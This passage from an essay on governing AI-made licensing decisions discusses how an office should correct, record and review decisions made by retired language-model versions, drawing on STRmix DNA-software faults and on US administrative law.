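| Institute of Environmental Science and Research, New Zealand | About 3,700 profiles | 7 | None |

The South Australian count includes only results that moved in the defendant's favor, although the fault could shift a ratio in either direction. Of the six ratios in the five reissued statements, four changed by a factor of two or less, and the largest change was from about 12.6 million to 500,000. STRmix calculates partly by random sampling, so some of the difference would have appeared without the fault. The statement calls the two largest changes "slightly larger" than normal variation, which seems to understate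 a 25-fold drop. Still, a ratio of 500,000 strongly supports the same conclusion. The developers, who had an obvious interest in saying so, said they knew of no false matches or retrials in Australia or New Zealand that resulted from the fault.

The laboratories could find the affected results because the fault occurred only under specific conditions. For example, the analyst had to treat the sample as a mixture from three or four people and assume that one of them was a known person. A fault in a language model is rarely described this precisely. But if the licensing office discovered that a version had ignored work at sea, it could search its stored applications for mentions of ships and send those files to an official.

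### Which response suits which version

When a version has been superseded, it is better to leave its decisions in force and protect existing permits at renewal than to redo every decision, provided that applicants can still ask for an individual error to be corrected. In the earlier example, adopting the new version's answers for all the old applications would overturn 500 settled results for a net gain of only 100 correct ones.

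They need that option because a superseded version can be badly wrong about one person. Bright, Morawitz and colleagues (2022), in *Regression test of various versions of STRmix*, reran old input files from samples with known donors through versions 2.5 and 2.9. In 178 comparisons with true donors, the versions mostly gave similar results, but version 2.5 wrongly excluded two people for whom version 2.9 gave ratios of about 100 million and 25 million. Bright and colleagues trace the difference to how each version allowed for stray DNA fragments, a method the developers had refined since version 2.5. Version 2.9 did worse with another true donor, whose ratio fell from about 14 million to 2,300.

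If a retired version had a defect, the office should identify everyone the defect could have affected and reconsider their cases without waiting for appeals, since most of them can't know about the defect. Suppose a fault in reading images affected 400 applicants and produced 200 wrong refusals. An official who reread those 400 files would find errors in half of them. The official would find errors in only a tenth of 10,000 decisions made by a version that had no such fault but was 90% accurate.

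If the defect produced approvals instead, the office should be slower to reverse them, because people may have bought equipment or turned down other work. It could check an engineer's competence first, and revoke her permit only if she failed or the danger was too great to wait for the result.

It isn't always clear whether a method was defective. The Supreme Court decided that *Chevron* had conflicted with a 1946 statute all along, but kept the holdings reached under it. Social Security, by contrast, treats the use of an unconstitutional law as an error. The two differ possibly because other people had relied on the *Chevron* rulings. In *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, Bressman and Stack (2025) studied two decades of regulations that one appeals court had affirmed under *Chevron*, and found that agencies seldom reversed the legal interpretations behind them. Reopening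 a refused benefit claim usually affects fewer people. This suggests that a licensing office should correct wrongful refusals more readily than wrongful approvals, even when the same defect caused both.

### What to store for a later review

An appeal may arrive after the model has been retired. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models, but the promise does not include a date when an office could use them again. The office therefore has to collect what a reviewer will need before the model is retired.

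| Record | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Model identifier that the provider returned, with the date | Which version decided the case, and which other cases it decided |
| Complete prompt and settings | Whether the instructions stated the rule correctly |
| The application as the model received it | Whether a page was missing or unreadable |
| Retrieved documents | Which past decisions the model saw |
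| The model's full output | Whether the office's software misread the answer |
| Reasons sent to the applicant, with any changes by an official | What the office told the applicant, and who decided it |

The office should record the values its software used, which may differ from those staff meant to set. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes* describes a fault that could change a setting during a calculation. A reviewer could detect the change later because the program's report showed the value used.

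Software should also copy identifiers and dates automatically. A forensic laboratory in Queensland recently checked 300 of its statements and found mistakes such as wrong case numbers or dates in 10% to 15% of them, according to KY Free Press' *Scandal hit DNA laboratory audits hundreds of cases*. Its director said the DNA analysis itself was sound. In a licensing office, a wrong date could lead a reviewer to blame the wrong model version.

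These records need to last as long as anyone can appeal or ask for reopening. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for logs would be much too short for an office with Social Security's four-year limit on reopening.

### What a rerun can prove

If the old version still runs, the reviewer can give it the stored prompt and application again. One rerun proves little, because the answer may vary by chance. Suppose the version refused an applicant and the reviewer runs the case twenty more times. Ten approvals and ten refusals would show that the result was close to a coin toss, which is a strong reason for an official to decide the case. Twenty refusals would show that the version consistently refuses this application, but not that the refusal is correct.

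Twenty approvals would be harder to interpret, because the original refusal might have been a rare result or the records might be incomplete. A version that refuses this applicant one time in ten would still approve him in all twenty runs about 12% of the time, so the reviewer couldn't conclude that the stored records were wrong.

The runs also have to be independent. Early versions of STRmix had a fault that gave every calculation started between midnight and one in the morning the same random seed. An analyst who repeated a calculation within that hour could have mistaken the matching result for independent confirmation.

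A rerun is most useful for finding out why the model decided as it did. The reviewer can change one fact, such as replacing "ships' boilers" with "factory boilers", and see whether the refusals stop. The written reasons can't settle this, as Posner and Saran's experiment showed. A newer version can't either, because it might react differently to the change.

Reruns can also reveal undisclosed functions. Buckleton and colleagues describe a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner no longer uses. When defense analysts reran one of the samples used to validate it, their result differed from the published one. They traced the difference to a function, not mentioned in the validation documents, that dropped parts of the DNA profile from the calculation. They could do this because they had a copy of the program, whereas customers of a commercial AI model don't have a copy of the model.

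The office can do some of this work in advance by running each refused application five more times on the day of the decision. If it refuses 3,000 applications a year, this will take 15,000 extra requests. A reviewer will then know which refusals were unstable, even after the model version is retired.

### Why a new decision is not a review

The purpose of an appeal is to determine whether the original decision was right, given the rules and the evidence at the time. Once the old version is gone, the office may be tempted to settle the appeal by running the application through its current model, but that would show what the office would decide today, possibly under different rules or precedents.

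The new version's answer is still useful evidence. In the same example, the old version was wrong in 60% of the cases where the new version disagreed with it, and in 7.4% of those where they agreed. An office that automatically followed the new version would overturn 200 correct decisions and confirm 700 wrong ones. It would do better to refer a case to an official when the two versions disagree.

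Under the *Chenery* doctrine, US courts judge an agency's action only by the grounds the agency itself gave for it. If the licensing office refused someone because of work at sea, it couldn't defend the refusal in court with a new model's argument about a missing reference. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026) describes a federal appeals judge's suggestion that, after *Loper Bright*, the doctrine may not apply to pure questions of what a statute means, because courts now answer those for themselves.

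A similar distinction helps an office that has retired its old model. An official can decide whether "relevant experience" includes ships' boilers by reading the rule and the stored application. The official needs the old model only for questions about its behavior, such as whether it would have approved the same record from someone with a domestic certificate. Some appeal bodies can also decide a case afresh. An office with that power can use it, but should tell the applicant that it is making a new decision and let them submit new evidence.

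### The shipmate's appeal

Suppose the version that refused the shipmate's application in September is retired the following May. In October, thirteen months after the refusal, he appeals. The office's current version approves the stored application in nine runs out of ten. He could apply again, but he is losing work because of the refusal and wants the office to withdraw it.

If the office leaves old decisions in force, the refusal stands. If he reapplies and the office kept only the outcomes of past cases, the current version can approve him. If the office also kept the readings behind those outcomes, the one behind his refusal counts against him and the one behind the engineer's approval counts for him, so an official has to decide which reading applies.

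Protecting people who gained does not help him, because he never had a permit. It helps the engineer, because the office would renew her permit even under a version that would refuse her if she applied today. The office would still treat the two differently for the same experience.

Under a reopening rule like Social Security's, he is a month too late to rely on the new reading. The current version's approval is not evidence about his work. He would succeed if the stored application showed that the model never received the certificate for his fourteen months in houses. If it shows that every page arrived and was legible, the rule gives him no remedy.

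The remaining option is to redo the decision, but an official first has to settle what the rule meant in September. The reason for the refusal, work on ships' boilers, is recorded in the stored letter, so the official can judge it without the retired model.

| What the official concludes | What follows for the shipmate | What follows for others |
|---|---|---|
| Work on ships' boilers counted | The office withdraws the refusal and grants the permit | The office reconsiders everyone the version refused for the same reason |
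| The rule allowed either reading | The March permit is a reason to approve him, if the office has the power to reconsider | Similar applicants can ask for the same treatment |
| Work on ships' boilers never counted | The refusal stands | The office checks the engineer's work before renewing her permit |

The version in the first row was defective because it refused people who met the rule, even though its software worked as designed. The office could find the other people wrongly refused by searching the applications that version decided between June and its retirement. Some of them may have given up on the trade after one refusal and never appealed.
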